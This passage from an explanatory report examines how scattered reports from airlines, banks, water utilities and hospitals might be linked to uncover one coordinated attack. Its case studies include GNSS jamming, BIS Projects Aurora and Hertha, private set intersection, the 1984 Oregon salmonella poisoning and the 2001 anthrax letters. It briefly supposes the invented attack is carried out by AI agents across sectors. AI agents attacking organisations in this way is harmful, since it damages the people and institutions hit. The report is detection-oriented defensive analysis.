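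The broadcasts also help to locate the transmitter. Jamming signals travel in nearly straight lines, so a jammer on the ground can reach only aircraft above its horizon. Its maximum range in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the square root of the aircraft's height in metres. For an airliner at 10,700 metres, that is about 425 kilometres, so the jammer must be inside a circle of that radius around the aircraft. Suppose a second airliner at the same height, 600 kilometres away, also loses its signal. If one jammer caused both losses, it must be where the two circles overlap, an area about 250 kilometres wide and 600 long. Each additional aircraft can shrink the area, and low-flying ones help most because their circles are smaller, with a radius of only about 225 kilometres at 3,000 metres. Aircraft that cross the region without trouble are less informative, since the jammer may be weak or pointing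 elsewhere.

Spoofing can leave an even clearer trace, because aircraft that accept the same false signal may all broadcast the same false position. In 2024, tracking maps showed airliners at Beirut's airport when they were actually flying over the eastern Mediterranean. Crews reported details missing from the broadcasts, such as which instruments failed and which false alarms sounded. Researchers have used both kinds of evidence to trace persistent interference to areas around the Baltic, the Black Sea and the eastern Mediterranean. Airlines can plan for this interference without knowing who operates the transmitters.

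This worked because one physical signal affects many aircraft in a similar way, and because the data are open and in a common format. The aircraft also send their data automatically, so no pilot has to notice a problem, judge it suspicious and report it. Detecting the invented attack would have none of these advantages, because its eight victims see different effects, would describe them in their own words and keep their records private. Interference also tends to return to the same places for months, which gives researchers far more than ten days to find it.

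### What the airline would report

The airline in the invented case has attributed its wrong maintenance record to a clerk's mistake. If the mechanic who found the old part fears blame for having fitted it, ASRS offers a good reason to report it. NASA might then warn the FAA that maintenance records can show the wrong age for a part. That warning would be useful for safety, but any public record would leave out the airline's name and the day.

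TSA's 24-hour reporting period would not begin, because nobody at the airline has identified a cyber incident. But if the supervisor checked the computer's log and found that a contractor's login had changed the record at three in the morning, the airline would have an incident to report to CISA. A European airline would probably also have to tell its aviation authority and the designer of the maintenance software, who might know of similar cases.

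Even if the water utility's report leaves out the contractor's name, a CISA analyst who got it from the airline could phone the contractor and ask which other clients that login could reach.

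## Financial reports and analysis across banks

The banks in the invented case have better records than the utility, the airline or the pharmacy. Every transfer has an amount, an exact time, a sender and a recipient, and it usually leaves a matching entry at another bank. Researchers have also used simulated payments to measure how much more banks find when they search their records together. The gain depends heavily on what the banks share.

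Financial firms send information to the authorities in three separate streams. Banks report customers who may be laundering money or committing fraud. They also report their own outages and cyberattacks to their supervisors. Brokers and exchanges send records of orders and trades to market regulators.

| Stream | Deadline | Volume | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports (US) | 30 days after detection, or 60 without a suspect | About 4.6 million in fiscal year 2023 | The Treasury's financial crime bureau, law enforcement, bank regulators |
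| Major incident reports under DORA (EU) | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after it learns of it, with a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one a month later | 3,383 in 2025 | The firm's supervisor and other authorities concerned |
| Notices under the 36-hour rule (US) | 36 hours after a bank determines that a serious incident has occurred | About 150 a year, by the regulators' own forecast | The bank's federal regulator |
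| Order and trade records (US shares and options) | 8 a.m. on the next trading day | Billions of records a day | The SEC and the industry's self-regulatory bodies |

### Suspicious activity reports

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a bank's confidential account of transactions that may involve a crime. American banks file SARs with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, generally when the suspicious transactions total at least $5,000. If a cyberattack was involved, FinCEN also asks banks to include network addresses and other traces of the attack, so SARs can contain indicators.

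An investigator who already has a name or an account number can search every bank's SARs at once, but the banks cannot. A bank may not tell the customer or other banks that it has filed a report. American banks can share their underlying suspicions with each other under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, and they exchange indicators through their sector's ISAC. But a bank has to suspect something before it asks, and it has to guess which other bank might know more.

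### Outages and cyberattacks

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies to report any technology incident that seriously harms the systems behind their critical or important functions. *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, gives a first-year total of 3,383 incidents. About a third affected more than one country. Only 10 per cent were related to cybersecurity, fewer than one a day across the EU, so a supervisor has good reason to expect that a new report describes a fault rather than an attack.

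DORA's threshold seems to classify some incidents as major even though they have little visible effect. About two thirds of the major incidents caused minor or no disruption, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026). DORA also requires a firm to report smaller incidents as one major incident if the same problem occurs twice within six months and the incidents together would meet the threshold. But each firm combines only its own incidents.

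The clearest cluster in the first year's reports had a common cause. On 27 February 2025, a rare hardware fault in a storage system stopped the Eurosystem's payment and settlement platforms for several hours. Some salaries and pensions arrived late, according to European Pensions' *Pensions sector among least affected by major ICT incidents in 2025*. nocash.ro (2026), a Romanian news site, links that outage and other shared events to jumps in the number of reports in February, April and May. One failure at a shared provider can produce many reports, as PayTechLaw's *Digital Resilience in Reality* points out. Everybody knew which platform had failed in February, but the same reports might have looked like a coordinated attack if the fault had been in a little-known software supplier.

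European supervisors are trying to see such connections sooner. Finance Magnates' *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings* reports that the supervisors have set up an exchange for cyber incidents and threat intelligence, and designated 19 technology suppliers as critical. These suppliers give them places to look for a common cause. Report quality is still uneven, and Pillsbury, a law firm, points to inconsistent practices across the EU. People outside the authorities see only anonymised totals, such as those in the European Supervisory Authorities' *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), so they cannot look for links themselves.

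The American 36-hour rule, in force since 2022, requires much less. A bank can notify its regulator by telephone or email, with no set form. This is quick and probably right for a bank in the middle of a crisis, but it gives an analyst few fields to compare.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has proposed a common format for reporting incidents. *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) defines 87 items of information, 39 of them optional. It sets no deadlines or thresholds, and the FSB does not collect reports. Each authority decides whether to adopt the format and how much of it to use.

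Some of FIRE's design would help link incidents. Every report can include a global code for the firm and the firm's own number for the incident, so two authorities could tell that they had the same event and not count it twice. The format also separates what happened from the cause, which a victim may not know for weeks. An authority can forward a report to another with a record of who has already received it.

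Other parts of FIRE would help less. The field for related incidents takes only the reporting firm's own incident numbers, so a bank cannot use it to link to a similar incident at another bank. Network addresses and file fingerprints go into an optional free-text box, where software will find them less reliably than in separate fields. The first version of FIRE also leaves out reports that an authority requests from many firms during a sector-wide incident. The FSB identified a need for these reports, and a supervisor who suspected an attack on several banks would want them.

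### Project Aurora

The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, has run two experiments on joint analysis. Both concern money laundering, which resembles the invented attack in that criminals split the money into transfers that look ordinary to each bank. Most banks look for such transfers with fixed rules about, for example, size or frequency. The Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) cites estimates that 90 to 95 per cent of the alerts these rules produce are false.

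For Aurora, the researchers generated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses, who used 29 financial institutions in six countries. They then planted laundering schemes in the data, none lasting more than 14 days. In a typical scheme, money leaves one account, spreads through layers of other accounts and is collected in a final one, with helpers taking a small cut at each step.

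The researchers compared views of the same payments from each institution, each country, and all six countries combined. They tested a set of fixed rules and four machine learning models on each view. A graph neural network, which learns from both the accounts and the pattern of connections between them, performed best. In a further round, they protected the data by encrypting identities and adding random noise to the transactions before combining them.

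| Who analyses what | Launderers found | Cut in false alarms, compared with rules at single institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Each institution alone, fixed rules | Up to 25% | None (the benchmark) |
| Each institution alone, machine learning | More than twice as many | About 40% |
| All countries' data together, unprotected | About 80% | More than 75% |
| All countries' data together, protected | About 75% | 80% |
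| National pools, with a model trained across borders | About 70% | More than 75% |
| National pools only, protected | About 60% | Close to that of the cross-border pool |
| No pooling, but a jointly trained model | Slightly under 70% | 40% |

The BIS's headline result is that joint analysis found up to three times as many launderers. This overstates the value of sharing data, because it compares fixed rules at single institutions with machine learning on pooled data. Machine learning at single institutions had already more than doubled the detection rate, to somewhat over 50 per cent, and pooling raised it to about 80 per cent. The reduction in false alarms was at least as important. For every 100 false alarms under the fixed rules, machine learning at single institutions produced about 60, and machine learning on data pooled nationally produced about 25.

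The last row of the table, federated learning, matters most for linking. Each institution trains a model on its own payments and shares only what the model has learned. This helps every institution recognise suspicious accounts, but nobody can see that an account at one bank is sending money to an account at another. Analysts may therefore detect many of the launderers but fail to link them.

### Project Hertha

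The second experiment, the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha* with the Bank of England, required much less data sharing. A payment system passes transfers between banks, so it already has data on money moving across the whole network. *Project Hertha* tested whether the system could help banks by sending them a risk score for each account, without any bank revealing its customers' private data.

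The researchers simulated a year of British-style retail payments, with 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, 308 million transactions and 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. Banks had full data on their own customers, including cash and card payments, while the payment system had only times, amounts, purposes and coded account numbers. Every method had to flag 1 per cent of accounts, so none could improve its score just by flagging more.

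Banks alone found 44 per cent of the illicit accounts, the payment system alone found 39 per cent, and banks using the payment system's scores found 49 per cent. About 1 per cent of accounts were illicit and each method flagged 1 per cent, so the same percentages of flags were correct. Adding the scores to the banks' own analysis therefore reduced the number of innocent accounts in every 100 flagged from about 56 to 51. The BIS calls the improvement "material, but small", which seems fair. However, the scores doubled the accuracy for some complex schemes with many accounts at many banks.

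Hertha isolates the value of sharing better than Aurora does, because it used the same kind of model with and without the shared scores. Hertha's smaller gain does not disprove Aurora's larger one, since Aurora's strongest arrangement combined all the transactions, while Hertha's banks received only a score.

Hertha compared models trained on labelled past cases with models that looked for anything unusual. On the payment system's data, the trained models found 39 per cent of illicit accounts across all schemes. The others found 6 per cent, and more than nine in ten of their flags were false. Models trained on seven types of scheme still found 31 per cent of the illicit accounts in three types left out of the training, so training on some kinds of laundering helps a model detect others. But a cross-sector attack by AI agents has few labelled precedents of any kind, so a system built to find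 one might perform more like the models that had no labelled cases.

### How far to trust simulated payments

Real payment data from many banks are hard to obtain, for good privacy reasons, so both projects simulated theirs. The researchers checked the ordinary payments against real statistics. They could not check the simulated laundering the same way, because most laundering goes undetected and nobody knows what a representative sample looks like. They based the laundering schemes on expert advice and published cases, then trained models on labelled examples from the same simulation. Real launderers may not follow those patterns, and may change their methods once banks learn to detect them.

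The simulations were also simpler than real banking. In Aurora, every institution recorded the same fields in the same way, and no entries were missing. Hertha left out business accounts and covered only one country's payment system. The size of the gains is therefore uncertain, but it is hard to doubt the basic finding that a single bank, however good its software, cannot detect patterns that exist only across banks.

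The BIS has called for trials on real data, and the second phase of the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* aims to run a series of them, according to the project's web page, updated in July 2025.

### Matching records without revealing the rest

Banks may be unwilling or legally unable to share their customers' records, even to catch criminals. Private set intersection lets two banks find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest.

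Suppose two banks each have a list of accounts that received odd transfers. They could scramble the account numbers with a public formula and compare the results. But account numbers are short enough that either bank could scramble every possible number and look up the other's entries. Private set intersection prevents this with secret keys. One common version has four steps:

1. The banks agree which field to compare and how to write it, so that the same account looks identical on both lists.
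2. Each bank converts every account number into another number with a public formula and raises that to a secret power. It keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime number that both banks use.
3. The banks swap lists, and each raises the other's entries to its own secret power. The second bank returns the first bank's entries in their original order.
4. The first bank compares the two lists, both of which now carry both powers. Where two entries agree, the original accounts were the same, and the order tells the first bank which accounts they are.

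For example, suppose the prime is 23, the banks' secret powers are 3 and 5, and the public formula turns a shared account into the number 5. The first bank calculates 5³, which is 125, and sends 10, the remainder after dividing by 23. The second bank raises 10 to the fifth power and gets a remainder of 19. The second bank sends 20, the remainder of 5⁵, and the first bank raises it to the third power and also gets 19. An account that started as 7 would end as 14, so it would not match. Real systems use numbers so large that neither bank can work out the other's secret power in practice.

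The banks still learn the length of each other's lists, and a dishonest bank could add accounts to its list to find out whether the other bank has them. These weaknesses seem tolerable for a small group of banks that trust one another to follow the rules.

Joint computation goes further than matching because it lets the banks calculate results from their combined records. Suppose five banks want to know how much money one account received from all of them in total. A bank that sent $900 splits the figure into five random parts that add up to 900, such as 4,120, −2,700, 310, −1,500 and 670. It keeps one part and gives one to each of the other banks, which do the same with their own figures. Each bank then adds up the parts it holds and announces the sum. The five sums add up to the total, and no bank sees another's figure.

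This technique is called secure multi-party computation. Homomorphic encryption achieves something similar by having the banks encrypt their figures and a central computer add or multiply them without decrypting them. In principle, the computer can run a whole detection model on encrypted records by combining enough of these operations.

Aurora's researchers first tried to encrypt everything in this way, but the encrypted data were too large, even for computers with up to 70 gigabytes of memory, so they encrypted only the identities and added noise to the rest. They did not test private set intersection or multi-party computation. Swift, the bank messaging network, has since tried privacy tools with 13 banks on more than 10 million test transactions. According to AMLP Forum's *Swift with 13 global banks develop AI-driven privacy-focused tools*, the banks could check intelligence about suspicious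 accounts in real time.

### When nobody knows which field to match

Private matching requires the parties to know in advance what to compare. Two banks can compare recipient accounts because both record them and know that a shared recipient would be interesting. A bank and a hospital pharmacy have no such obvious field. The bank has account numbers and the pharmacy has stock codes, but the shared trace of an attack on both might be a contractor's login, a network address or the time of night when somebody changed a record.

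An analyst who could read both sets of records might notice by chance that the same maintenance company appears in each. Encryption is meant to prevent that kind of browsing, so it also prevents such unexpected discoveries. The method also requires organisations to record data in the same format. If one records a login as "j.smith" and another as "smithj", the encrypted versions won't match.

Somebody has to narrow the search before the organisations compare records, which requires a suspicion about who was attacked or what the victims share. If they compared everything, many innocent values would match, such as the address of a large cloud provider or the name of a popular payroll company, and the more fields they compared, the more coincidences they would find. Each comparison would also reveal a little more about their records. The number of possible comparisons also rises steeply with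 the number of organisations. The eight victims in the invented case form 28 pairs, while the roughly 316,000 organisations that may have to report under CIRCIA form about 50 billion.

### The flash crash

Complete records do not guarantee a quick or certain answer, as the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 showed. American share prices plunged that afternoon, then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent.

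Regulators had precise records of the orders. In a joint report that September, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission emphasised a mutual fund company's automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. They did not identify Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded the same futures from his parents' house in London. US prosecutors charged him in April 2015, almost five years after the crash. He had been spoofing, which means placing large orders he meant to cancel so that other traders would believe the price was about to move. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

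The exchange had questioned Sarao about his cancelled orders as early as 2009. He placed his orders in one market, under his own account, and their exact times were recorded. Investigators therefore had far more evidence than they would have in the hypothetical case, but they still took years to connect his conduct with the events of that day.

The authorities may also have overstated the link between the trader's orders and the crash. They said that his orders had contributed to it, but he had traded in much the same way on many other days without a crash, and he switched off his program shortly before the steepest fall. He was guilty of spoofing, but his role in causing the crash remains disputed. Investigators who find someone breaking the rules at the time of an incident may be tempted to blame that person for everything else that happened, which can produce a false link.

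After the crash, the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the database of orders and trades that now forms the third stream. The database covers shares and options but not futures, so it would not contain Sarao's orders.

A more recent proposal would give analysts less detail. In *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025) suggest an international database of incidents involving AI trading. They found 20 such incidents on regulators' websites, none of which appeared in four prominent public databases of AI incidents. To protect firms' secrets, their database would record prices and volumes as percentages and leave out all dates and times.

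They tested the idea on 2,999 synthetic incidents modelled on the 20 real ones, and found five groups that they matched to normal trading and various kinds of manipulation. This is weak evidence, because their method always produces as many groups as the user asks for, and 20 cases are very few to build a simulation on. Leaving out times would also be a serious loss, since a few minutes are central to the dispute in Sarao's case. It would remove more than the public ASRS records do, which at least give the month.

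### What the five banks would report

Suppose each of the five banks in the invented case handles four odd transfers of $900. Each bank's total is $3,600, which is below the $5,000 at which it would normally have to file a SAR, although the five together handled $18,000. A bank may file voluntarily, but it would need a reason to examine the transfers more closely. If one bank becomes suspicious on the fifth day and treats the 60-day limit as its deadline because it has no suspect, its report may arrive on day 65, although the attack ended on day ten. The other two streams would probably contain nothing, since the transfers don't interrupt any service or involve shares.

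Joint analysis would have a better chance. If the money from all five banks gathers in one account, private matching of recipients would reveal it, provided the banks had agreed to compare them. If the actor uses a different recipient at each bank, the connection appears only when the money moves on. A network model like Aurora's might then find it, and ten days is within the range Aurora tested.

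Investigators who succeeded would have linked five of the eight victims and would most likely conclude they had found an ordinary fraud ring. To connect the banks to the water utility, they would need other evidence, such as a network address that the thief used at both. A bank could include that address in the SAR it files with FinCEN, and the utility's manager could include it in her voluntary report to CISA. Somebody would still have to think of comparing a money laundering file with a report about a phishing email.

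## Disease surveillance and hospital incident reports

Epidemiologists have long experience finding one source behind scattered cases. When people across a city fall ill with the same infection, investigators interview them, compare the germs in a laboratory and look for a meal or building the patients shared. The source is nearly always natural or accidental, so investigators seldom suspect an attack. During a 1984 outbreak in Oregon, they considered sabotage and rejected it. They learned that the outbreak was deliberate only a year later, after the attackers had fallen out with one another.

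Hospitals also report faulty devices, stolen data and missing drugs. These reports go to different offices, and most arrive too late to help with an attack that lasts ten days.

### Five kinds of report

| Report | Sender and recipient in the United States | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notifiable disease | Doctors and laboratories tell the local or state health department, which tells the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Varies by state and disease; states should phone CDC within 4 hours about anthrax of unknown origin |
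| Emergency department visits | Hospital computers send data to health departments and CDC | None, but most data arrive within about a day |
| Device failure | Hospitals tell the manufacturer about serious injuries, and also the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths; manufacturers tell the FDA about both, and about dangerous malfunctions | 10 working days for hospitals; 30 days for manufacturers, or 5 working days in urgent cases |
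| Breach of patient data | Hospitals tell the federal health department's civil rights office | 60 days after discovery if the breach affects at least 500 people, otherwise 60 days after the end of the year |
| Missing controlled drugs | Pharmacies tell the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) | One business day after discovering a theft or significant loss, with a full form within 45 days |

Suppose an intruder alters the settings of a hospital's infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, and copies patients' records. If a pump seriously injures someone, the hospital reports the injury to the manufacturer. It reports the copied records to the civil rights office, perhaps weeks later. If the pumps malfunction without harming anyone, the hospital doesn't have to report the malfunction.

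The manufacturer has the best chance of noticing a pattern in the pumps, since it hears from many hospitals. But the FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, nearly all about ordinary failures, and an engineer who reads one will look for a defect first. The health sector's ISAC can share indicators with its members, but only after someone has recognised an attack.

### Counting symptoms

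A laboratory may need days to identify an infection. Syndromic surveillance is faster because it counts symptoms before anyone has a diagnosis. Hospital computers send the main complaint from each emergency visit. Software then sorts the visits into groups such as fever or rash and compares each group's daily count with its expected level. About four in five American emergency departments take part.

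One common rule, known as C2, works like this for a single symptom at a single hospital:

1. The software takes the daily counts for a week that ended three days ago. The gap keeps the first days of an outbreak from raising the expected level.
2. It calculates the average and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the counts vary from day to day.
3. It raises an alert if today's count is more than three standard deviations above the average.

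For example, if the seven counts are 18, 22, 20, 25, 19, 21 and 22, the average is 21 and the standard deviation is about 2.3. The software raises an alert at 28 visits.

Seven days are a small sample, so this rule gives more false alarms than "three standard deviations" suggests. If the counts follow a bell curve around a steady average, about 1.5 per cent of ordinary days will trigger an alert. A health department that follows ten symptoms at 100 hospitals can expect about 15 false alarms a day. It can require a larger excess before it acts, but then it will notice small outbreaks later or miss them.

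Pooling the counts helps detect outbreaks spread thinly across hospitals. Suppose ten hospitals like the one above each see three extra patients. None would normally reach its alert level of 28 visits. Together they expect 210 visits, with a standard deviation of about 7.3 if their counts vary independently, so the actual total of 240 exceeds the combined alert level of 232. As with the banks' payments, the pattern exists only in the combined data. The analyst must combine the right hospitals and symptom, and the method can only detect attacks that send people to hospital.

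### Oregon, 1984

On 17 September 1984, the health department in The Dalles, an Oregon town of about 10,500 people, began receiving reports of food poisoning among customers of two restaurants. The cause was salmonella, which the department had found only 16 times in the previous four years. A larger wave of illness followed within days. *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination* (Török, Tauxe and colleagues, 1997) reports 751 cases, most of them associated with ten restaurants. At least 45 people went to hospital, and nobody died.

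The early steps in the chain worked well. Doctors and patients reported the illness, officials compared the reports, and on 25 September the department closed every salad bar in town. Cases fell abruptly. Eight of the ten affected restaurants had salad bars, compared with three of the other 28.

Laboratory tests then showed that samples from 52 patients, covering all ten restaurants, contained bacteria with the same genetic profile. Yet the restaurants had no common supplier, they used two separate water systems, and the contaminated food differed between them. Two of the restaurants also hosted 20 private banquets during the outbreak, serving salads from the same kitchens and suppliers as their public salad bars. Investigators found no cases among banquet guests who hadn't also eaten elsewhere in town, which suggests that the bacteria got into the food after it reached the public salad bars.

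Investigators considered sabotage early on and rejected it for nine reasons. Among them, they knew of no motive, nobody had claimed responsibility, and police found no pattern of suspicious behaviour. Somebody must have contaminated the food repeatedly over several weeks, but they expected a saboteur to strike only once to avoid getting caught. Some restaurant workers had fallen ill before the customers, and the investigators knew of no earlier attack like it. They preferred more complicated explanations because they had seen each element in earlier outbreaks. CDC thought food handlers were the most likely source, according to OUPblog, although some residents suspected a nearby religious commune that was in conflict with the county over land use.

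The residents were right. At a press conference on 16 September 1985, described by The New Republic, the commune's guru, Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, accused his former deputy, Sheela, and other leaders of causing the outbreak. In October, investigators searched the commune's clinic and found an open vial of salmonella that matched the outbreak strain. Members testified that they had been rehearsing a plan to make voters too ill to take part in the November 1984 county election. They meant the rehearsal to be secret, so they had no reason to claim responsibility.

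Detection failed at the second step, judging an event suspicious. Investigators had good evidence of a common source but did not conclude that anyone had caused the outbreak deliberately. Török and colleagues think more suspicion might have led to the source sooner. They add that epidemiology can show how food probably became contaminated, but not why. They recommend involving the police when a large, puzzling outbreak doesn't fit any established pattern of contamination.

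Investigators had to interpret even the laboratory match with care. In the available tests, the bacteria from The Dalles also resembled those from two other Oregon outbreaks that year, at a hospital cafeteria and a Portland hotel, but nobody ever found a connection to either. An investigator who relied on the match alone might have blamed the commune for at least 62 more cases, and could well have been wrong.

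### New York, 1999

GAO's *West Nile Virus Outbreak* (2000) describes how two groups of investigators worked on the same virus for weeks without realising it. In late June 1999, a veterinarian in Queens was treating birds that seemed to have nervous disorders. Reports of dead birds increased through July and August, but the state's wildlife pathologist couldn't find the cause. Near the end of August, a specialist at a Queens hospital noticed more patients with brain inflammation than expected, several of them with an unusual muscle weakness, and phoned the city health department.

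On 3 September, CDC announced that the patients had St. Louis encephalitis, a disease that mosquitoes carry from birds to people. Health workers and members of the public asked whether the dead birds were connected to the illness. CDC officials said no, because St. Louis encephalitis was not known to kill birds. Their inference was reasonable, but the diagnosis was wrong. They might have doubted it sooner if they had treated the dead birds as evidence about whether it was correct.

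The bird investigators had trouble getting anyone to test their samples. The state's public health laboratory lacked the materials to test birds, so it sent the samples elsewhere. Zoo animals counted as neither wildlife nor livestock, so no animal health agency was responsible for them, and the Bronx Zoo's pathologist had to try one laboratory after another. Officials shared news in daily conference calls that sometimes lasted two hours and included more than 100 people, but they did not always invite the veterinarians. CDC's laboratory had the materials to identify the real virus but did not use them at first because its initial test had already given a plausible answer.

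The two investigations came together in the second half of September. State laboratory tests on patients kept coming back negative for St. Louis encephalitis, while a Connecticut laboratory thought it had found that virus in a dead bird. Either the diagnosis was wrong or the virus could kill birds after all. CDC and a Californian researcher then retested the samples, and by the week of 27 September CDC had confirmed that a virus like West Nile, which had never appeared in the Americas, was infecting both birds and people. Seven of the 62 confirmed human cases were fatal.

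The failure here came at the fourth step, comparing reports from different places. No attacker was involved, and the error did limited harm because the city's mosquito spraying was appropriate for either virus. But comparing reports of sick people and dead birds is much easier than comparing reports from a hospital and an airline. Both groups of investigators were studying a disease in the same city during the same weeks, and people kept asking whether the human and bird cases were connected.

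In October, a media report suggested that someone might have deliberately introduced the virus that caused the outbreak. The Central Intelligence Agency investigated and found no evidence of this.

### The anthrax letters, 2001

On the morning of 2 October 2001, Dr Bush, an infectious disease specialist in Florida, examined a 63-year-old photo editor with a severe, unexplained illness. By two that afternoon he was convinced it was anthrax. He phoned the local health department, said he thought his patient was a victim of bioterrorism and sent samples to a state laboratory, according to the police news site Police1. The state confirmed the diagnosis on 4 October.

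His suspicion was easier to act on than one about a wrong stock figure, because doctors had last seen inhaled anthrax in the United States in 1976 and even a single case was alarming. *First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax in the United States* (Traeger, Wiersma and colleagues, 2002) describes how investigators retraced the patient's previous 60 days. They found no natural source at his home or on his travels, but did find anthrax on his computer keyboard and in his mailbox at work. Coworkers remembered him holding a sheet of paper with white powder on it close to his face on 19 September.

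Seven people fell ill before the Florida patient did. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan et al., 2002) lists when each of the 22 patients developed symptoms and was diagnosed. The first, a New York Post employee, developed symptoms on 22 September but was not diagnosed until 19 October. Six of the seven had the milder skin form, which doctors could mistake for an infected spider bite. The seven lived in three states and had different doctors, so nobody connected their cases until doctors learned from the Florida diagnosis what to look for. Doctors then identified all seven between 12 and 19 October.

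The delay may have led to deaths. Two of the early patients were postal workers in New Jersey, who fell ill on 26 and 28 September. The attacker posted more letters, postmarked 9 October, which passed through high-speed sorting machines in New Jersey and Washington. Investigators did not expect sealed envelopes to endanger the people who sorted them, and two postal workers from Maryland died. An earlier diagnosis in New Jersey would have shown that sealed letters could infect postal staff, although skin infections alone might not have revealed the danger of breathing the spores.

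The second step failed for seven earlier patients but worked in Florida, where one doctor recognised something extraordinary. After his phone call, the later steps worked quickly. Laboratories found indistinguishable anthrax in four envelopes, 17 specimens from patients and 106 samples from buildings and equipment. A 94-year-old woman in Connecticut died with no known exposure, but postal sorting records led investigators to an envelope that had gone through a machine 15 seconds after one of the anthrax letters. It had been delivered four miles from her home, and it tested positive. Cross-contaminated mail is a plausible but unproven explanation for her infection.

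Health departments also searched for further victims by monitoring symptoms. *Surveillance for Anthrax Cases Associated with Contaminated Letters* (Tan, Sandhu and colleagues, 2002) describes the effort in New Jersey, Delaware and Pennsylvania. Over eight weeks, hospitals there reported 240,160 visits and 464 possible cases of inhaled anthrax, of which staff followed up 214. Stricter criteria reduced the reports from 18 a day to three. Jernigan and colleagues report that such monitoring, across metropolitan areas with 10.5 million people, found no additional cases. This was reassuring, but it took a lot of work, and staff already knew which disease they were looking for. Most of the actual cases were found through doctors, laboratories and patients.

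The criminal investigation made comparison harder because investigators withheld some information to protect a future prosecution. Many health officials may therefore not have seen facts that could have helped them. According to GAO's *Bioterrorism* (2003), CDC later created a permanent post for a liaison officer with the FBI.

### Scoring an outbreak

Investigators like those in Oregon can now use a checklist to assess whether an outbreak was deliberate. Grunow and Finke (2002), in *A procedure for differentiating between the intentional release of biological warfare agents*, developed the best-known one after people in Kosovo asked whether an epidemic of tularemia, a bacterial disease, was a biological attack. An assessor scores each criterion, weighted by importance, and the total indicates how likely a deliberate release is. The criteria cover the political, military and social situation,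 the features of the germ, and the course and symptoms of the epidemic. For Kosovo, the total indicated that a deliberate release was "doubtful".

Suppose an assessor uses a simplified version of the method to score the Oregon outbreak, giving each of five questions 0 to 3 points and multiplying the points by a weight. The questions follow the method's broad themes, but the weights and points are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

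| Question | Weight | Points, autumn 1984 | Points, after October 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a conflict that might motivate an attack? | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Is the germ unusual, or its origin suspicious? | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Did it spread in an unusual way? | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Are the timing and number of cases unusual? | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Are the symptoms unusual? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted total, out of 33 | | 15 | 25 |

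If the threshold for "probably deliberate" is 22 points, two thirds of the maximum, the Oregon outbreak scores well below it in 1984 and well above it a year later. All ten extra points come from the commune's plan and the vial in its clinic. Neither was in the medical evidence, so health officials would have needed help from the police or an informant to score those questions properly.

The real method has also missed most attacks in later tests. Chen, Chughtai and MacIntyre (2019), in *Recalibration of the Grunow–Finke Assessment Tool to Improve Performance*, applied it to 11 historical outbreaks, eight unnatural and three natural. The method identified only three of the eight unnatural outbreaks (38 per cent), though it raised no false alarms. They then removed some criteria, changed the weights, added a criterion called "special insights" and set a new threshold. After trying 238 versions,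 they had one that classified all 11 outbreaks correctly.

That perfect score is weak evidence, because with 238 attempts and only 11 outbreaks, a good fit is likely even if the version works badly on new cases. The researchers also tested it on two further outbreaks, one of each kind, and it got both right, but random guessing would do that one time in four. *Natural outbreaks and bioterrorism* makes the same general criticism of such methods, that their criteria and weights come from past events and have not been shown to work on new ones.

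Three natural outbreaks are also far too few to measure a false alarm rate. A method that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of natural outbreaks would have an 86 per cent chance of classifying all three correctly. If one outbreak in 1,000 were deliberate, that method would produce about 50 false alarms for every real attack, even if it detected every attack.

An unnatural outbreak can be an accident rather than an attack. In *Origin of the H1N1 (Russian influenza) pandemic of 1977*, Kalyar, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a modified version of the method and found a high probability that the pandemic was unnatural. They consider this consistent with a live vaccine that its makers had not weakened enough.

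A checklist can still be useful if it makes investigators ask about motive before they rule it out. According to *Converging and emerging threats to health security*, public health agencies do not routinely use such tools and assume by default that epidemics are natural. This assumption is nearly always correct because so few are deliberate, but it would do less harm if investigators treated it as a starting point and wrote down what evidence would make them call the police.

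### Surveillance since 2025

Surveillance has lost staff and scope since the start of 2025. The federal health department announced about 2,400 job cuts at CDC that spring but later reversed some of them. FoodNet, CDC's most thorough food-poisoning programme, required its ten sites to track eight infections until July 2025, when CDC reduced the list to two, including Salmonella. States still report others, such as listeria, through the ordinary system.

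Under the International Health Regulations, a country must assess a possible international emergency within 48 hours and notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of that assessment. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level of alert for pandemics, but the United States rejected them. It left the WHO in January 2026. By then, the WHO had cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

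The loss of staff may matter most for detecting an attack. In 1999, New York City's health department had about eight people to monitor more than 50 diseases, and officials told GAO that even this small staff had been critical to the quick response. Software can count emergency visits with fewer people, but someone still has to answer when a doctor calls about an unusual case.

### What the hospital pharmacy would report

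The pharmacist in the invented case attributed the apparently missing boxes to a miscount. Nobody fell ill and no medical device failed, so neither syndromic surveillance nor device-failure reporting would detect the incident. If the boxes held an opioid, she might have to report a significant loss to the DEA within one business day, but the DEA would probably look for a thief on the hospital's staff.

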